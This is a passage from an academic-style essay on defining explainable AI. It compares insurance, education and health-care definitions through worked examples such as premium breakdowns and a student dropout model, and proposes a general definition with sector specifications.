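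An obvious objection is that this definition is too broad. Nyrup and Robinson imagine relatives who ask why a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. If the explanation's only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, and they believed in astrology, the position of the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that truth nearly always matters too. They also think it is better for critics to openly challenge the purpose as paternalistic or manipulative than to argue about the word "explanation".

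That is reasonable for a discussion among researchers, but riskier in a regulation. An insurer could say that the purpose of its letters is to reassure customers, and the false reason in case D would serve that purpose well. A general definition can leave the audience and purpose open and still require every explanation to be accurate.

The approach has spread beyond medicine. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) also starts from the idea that an explanation is for someone and about something. In 2026 Nyrup and other colleagues revised explanatory pragmatism and applied it to three cases, one of them a school lesson about AI. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, they now treat explaining as interaction rather than the transfer of information. This suits teachers, who rarely explain anything all at once, and matches the Delphi panel's wish to ask further questions.

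### Doing without a definition

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by researchers from several disciplines, report that some writers consider trying to define explainable AI futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary. They cite Maya Krishnan, Zachary Lipton, and Ehsan and Riedl. Of these objections, the claim that a definition is unnecessary seems the hardest to answer. If people want explanations in order to detect discrimination, they can look for discrimination in the results, as Krishnan suggests in "Against Interpretability". Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), found that the motives for interpretability are diverse and sometimes in conflict, which is a reason to name and pursue each aim separately.

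Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* shows how this could work in medicine. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure the model generalises, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. A hospital could check that the model generalises by testing it on patients from other hospitals. Grote considers explainable AI the main response to opacity, but he also discusses the alternatives of relying on evidence that a model is reliable and building models that are interpretable from the start.

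But people can't pursue every aim this way, because some aims consist partly of understanding. For example, a customer can't properly contest an insurer's refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Even if researchers dropped the word, judges and companies would still have to decide what the GDPR's right to an explanation means.

Ehsan and Riedl (2022) argue more mildly, in *Social Construction of XAI*, that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable yet. They compare XAI with the bicycle. Early bicycles had no brakes because the young men who rode them enjoyed the danger, and designs settled only after many groups had tried their own ideas. Ehsan and Riedl think that if XAI researchers had settled early on a meaning that suited developers, later work on explanations for ordinary people would have had little room to grow.

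The bicycle comparison also supports having a general definition. Mountain bikes and racing bikes suit different riders, but both are bicycles, and a definition of "bicycle" that left the wheel size open would not have stopped anyone from inventing either. A definition of explainable AI that named developers as the only audience could have done harm. Ehsan and Riedl still want authors to be precise about what they mean by explainability and to show how it serves the field's shared goals. Longo and colleagues call something similar the minimal solution, though they would rather define the terms once and for all.

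Ehsan and Riedl also point out that AI research has advanced without an agreed meaning of "intelligence". In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reply to a similar argument, that deep learning's methods came before its theory. They argue that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became measurably better, while XAI has no comparably clear sign of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion. Rudin is a co-author despite her doubts about an all-purpose definition. Her doubts are compatible with the paper because it asks researchers to define the aim of each method for its users.

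The paper also surveyed 617 XAI papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. The papers were classified by a language model, and in a check of 25 answers, 88% matched the researchers' own. The 11% is therefore a rough figure, but the gap between the two percentages is too large for classification errors alone to explain.

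### The insurance definition in a college

One way to judge a sector definition is to use it in another sector. Suppose a college has a model that uses attendance, marks, logins to the college website and age at enrolment to estimate each student's chance of dropping out. It sends tutors the names of students whose risk is above 50%.

Much of the insurance definition by Owens and colleagues also works in education. If a tutor learns that a student's predicted risk of 70% came from low attendance and a failed first test, the tutor understands how the inputs relate to the prediction. But different pathways are "key", because a tutor cares most about facts that can still change, such as attendance. The term "end-users" again leaves out the person affected, who in this case is the student.

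The requirement to maintain predictive accuracy causes more trouble. Suppose the model flags 100 students and 70 of them would leave if nobody intervened. Good explanations help tutors persuade 20 of those 70 to stay, so only 50 leave. The share of correct warnings falls from 70% to 50% because the explanations were useful. The college could avoid this by measuring accuracy on past students who received no help, but the definition doesn't mention that. The problem hardly arises in motor insurance, since a quote rarely changes whether the driver has an accident.

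### The health-care definition and a premium

The definition by Kyrimi and colleagues covers a model's workings and its output, but an insurance customer may want more than the output explained. Suppose the model estimates her claims at £560, and the insurer adds £150 for running costs and profit and £90 for tax, making her premium £800. A perfect explanation of the output would account for only the £560. If her premium had gone up because of the tax, that explanation would not cover the increase.

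The same gap exists in hospitals. A model may estimate a patient's risk at 30%, but a doctor decides whether to operate. A patient who asks why she needs surgery wants to know more than why the model estimated 30%. The doctor is less likely to notice the gap because she made the decision herself.

Some of the panel's attributes of a good explanation also suit doctors better than customers. The panel wanted explanations to use the terms of the field, but "loss ratio" would mean little to most drivers. The panel also wanted explanations to communicate uncertainty. An underwriter may need to know how uncertain the £560 is, but this probably matters less to the customer, who will be charged exactly £800.

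A hospital and its doctors both want the right treatment, so it is fairly safe to assume that an explanation "intended to assist" the doctors really is meant to help them. But an insurer may save money if a customer doesn't contest her premium, so she has more reason to want accuracy as a firm requirement, even if doctors could manage with it as one attribute among several.

### Two reasons a definition may not transfer

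A definition that works in one sector may fail in another because the two sectors have different concepts of explanation, or because they share a concept but the people in them need to understand different things. We can test this by holding the audience, subject and purpose constant and checking whether people still disagree about what counts as an explanation. If they no longer disagree, the sectors share a concept.

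| Problem | Source of the definition | Applied to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "End-users" omits students | Insurance | Education | Different people need to understand |
| "Key" pathways are those a tutor can influence | Insurance | Education | They need to understand different things |
| The model's output is only part of the price | Health care | Insurance | They need to understand different things |
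| Technical terms confuse the customer | Health care | Insurance | Different people need to understand |
| Successful help lowers accuracy | Insurance | Education | A fault in the definition |

The last problem isn't a difference between sectors' concepts, because the accuracy requirement also gave odd results for insurers.

Doctors often want to know causes, but this doesn't show that medicine needs its own concept of explainable AI. According to *Explainable AI in healthcare*, many people in healthcare need causal explanations, which XAI methods often can't provide, although the methods are good at description. A question about what made a patient ill is about the world, not the model, and insurers ask such questions too, such as why drivers in one postcode have more accidents.

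Definitions do differ in concept over whether an explanation must accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Ehsan and Riedl note that in research on question-answering systems, an explanation is often a text that justifies the correct answer, which may be sound even if the model reached that answer in some other way. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model necessary in most cases, but allow that it may not be when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one output. Two people could agree that a customer wants to know why the model raised her premium and still disagree about whether a false answer is a bad explanation or not an explanation at all.

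Giving each sector its own definition would not settle whether explanations must be faithful, because definitions differ on this even within medicine. Markus and colleagues require explanations to be faithful, while Kyrimi and colleagues leave faithfulness out of their definition and rate it separately.

### How a sector review could improve a general definition

Longo and colleagues recommend starting with how people already use the terms, comparing the proposed definitions and judging them by agreed criteria. A review of one sector could add evidence that general writers lack, because it can find out how practitioners judge real examples. It could proceed as follows:

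1. Separate borrowed definitions from native ones. Reviewers trace each definition to its earliest source, and count three copies of the same sentence once.
2. Code the definitions by part, recording who should understand what, for what purpose, and whether the explanation must be accurate.
3. Collect cases that practitioners accept or reject as explanations, along with their reasons.
4. Apply the general definition to the same cases and list the disagreements.
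5. Revise the general definition where it is at fault, or explain what is gained by departing from the practitioners' usage.

Zhang and colleagues coded definitions by sorting their keywords under where, why, whom, what and how. "AI" was the most frequent keyword in definitions of XAI and explainability but did not appear in those of "explanation", which suggests that researchers regard explanation as an older and wider idea. Counting keywords can't replace reading the definitions, however. "User" was common in definitions of all three terms, but the count doesn't show whether the user has to understand the system or only operates it.

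To illustrate the later steps, suppose researchers show tutors a dozen notes about students the college's model has flagged, and ask whether each note explains why the model flagged the student. They then compare the tutors' answers with a general definition that requires an accurate account but does not specify its audience, subject or purpose.

Tutors might reject an accurate note that attributes a student's risk mainly to her age at enrolment, because they can't change her age. This would show that explanations for tutors should be about factors they can influence. The researchers would record that requirement for the sector and leave the general definition unchanged.

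The tutors might also accept a fluent but false note, then reject it after learning that it is false, which would support the accuracy requirement. If they still accepted it, the researchers would have to reconsider the requirement or defend it.

Tutors might reject an accurate, readable note about the right factors because it leaves out how certain the prediction is. If underwriters and doctors reject similar notes for the same reason, the general definition may be missing a requirement. The tutors' complaint alone wouldn't show this, since it might reflect only their own needs.

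The three sector studies did little of this:

| Step | Owens and colleagues (insurance) | Altukhi and Pradhan (education) | Kyrimi and colleagues (health care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate borrowed from native | No, relied on general definitions | No | Partly, excluded papers that only repeated a definition |
| Code by part | No, coded methods | Partly, grouped definitions by theme | Yes, cut them into fragments |
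| Collect accepted and rejected cases | No | No | Partly, asked which of two explanations people preferred |
| Test a general definition on the cases | No | No | No, the panel rated wording |
| Revise the general definition | No, wrote a sector definition | No | No, revised its own definition |

Altukhi and Pradhan credit each definition to the education paper where they found it, so readers can't see that definitions were copied. They also present the most common words as a word cloud, which doesn't show who is supposed to understand what. Kyrimi and colleagues came closest to replacing or improving the general definition, because they showed their panel actual explanations.

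### The cost of many definitions and of a vague one

For a regulator, the main problem with having many definitions is that the same system may be explainable under one and not under another. A financial group might use similar models for loans, motor insurance and health insurance. If each supervisor had its own definition, a letter giving reasons for refusing a loan might count as an explanation, while a letter giving the same kind of reasons for refusing insurance might not. Supervisors can reasonably impose different duties for loans and insurance, but using "explain" to mean different things would be confusing.

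Differing definitions make results hard for researchers to compare. One study may report that a method improved explainability because tutors predicted the model's outputs better, and another because doctors liked the explanations more. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who between them had used 40 different methods. Of the 34, 23.5% had not known which method to choose, and 44.1% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small and may not be typical, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variety may reflect different tasks. Still, it is hard to judge an explanation without knowing what it is supposed to achieve.

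A shared definition makes comparison possible only if researchers also state how they have filled its open places. Counterfactual explanations, which Moshkovitz and colleagues praise for their clear objective, illustrate this. Let x be the facts about a person, f the model and x′ an altered set of facts. The method looks for the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired outcome and x′ ∈ A.

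Here d measures the size of the change and A contains the changes that are possible. The paper points out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless if it depends on changing someone's age or race. For a driver, A excludes becoming older but includes switching to a less powerful car. For a student, it excludes changing last term's marks but includes improving attendance. The formula is the same in both sectors, and people who know the sector decide what belongs in A and how to measure change.

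A definition can also be too abstract to be useful. The Delphi panel's second version didn't distinguish an explanation from a price quote. Nyrup and Robinson's definition and the relational one both leave parts open, which an insurer would be tempted to fill with easy choices.

Defining the audience as all users is no better. Emamirad and colleagues want explanations that all types of users, both experts and end-users, can understand. The specialists' report in case E would then have to be clear to the customer too, but she can't follow it, and the auditor needs the detail.

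An abstract definition is the easier of the two to repair. A regulator can keep it and add a short specification for each use, while requiring accuracy everywhere:

| | Motor premium | Student dropout | Stroke prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | A typical policyholder | A tutor with no training in statistics | A radiologist |
| Subject | Which facts raised the price, and by how much | Which factors raised the risk, and which can still change | The evidence for and against a stroke |
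| Purpose | To correct a mistake or contest the price | To decide what help to offer | To decide whether to agree with the model |

If tutors need something else, the college's regulator can change one column without affecting insurers or hospitals. Reconciling several definitions already written into different laws would be much harder. Specifications also leave room for the new audiences that Ehsan and Riedl want to protect, since each needs only a new column. Insurers, teachers and doctors know best what belongs in their own columns, so sector reviews can contribute most there.
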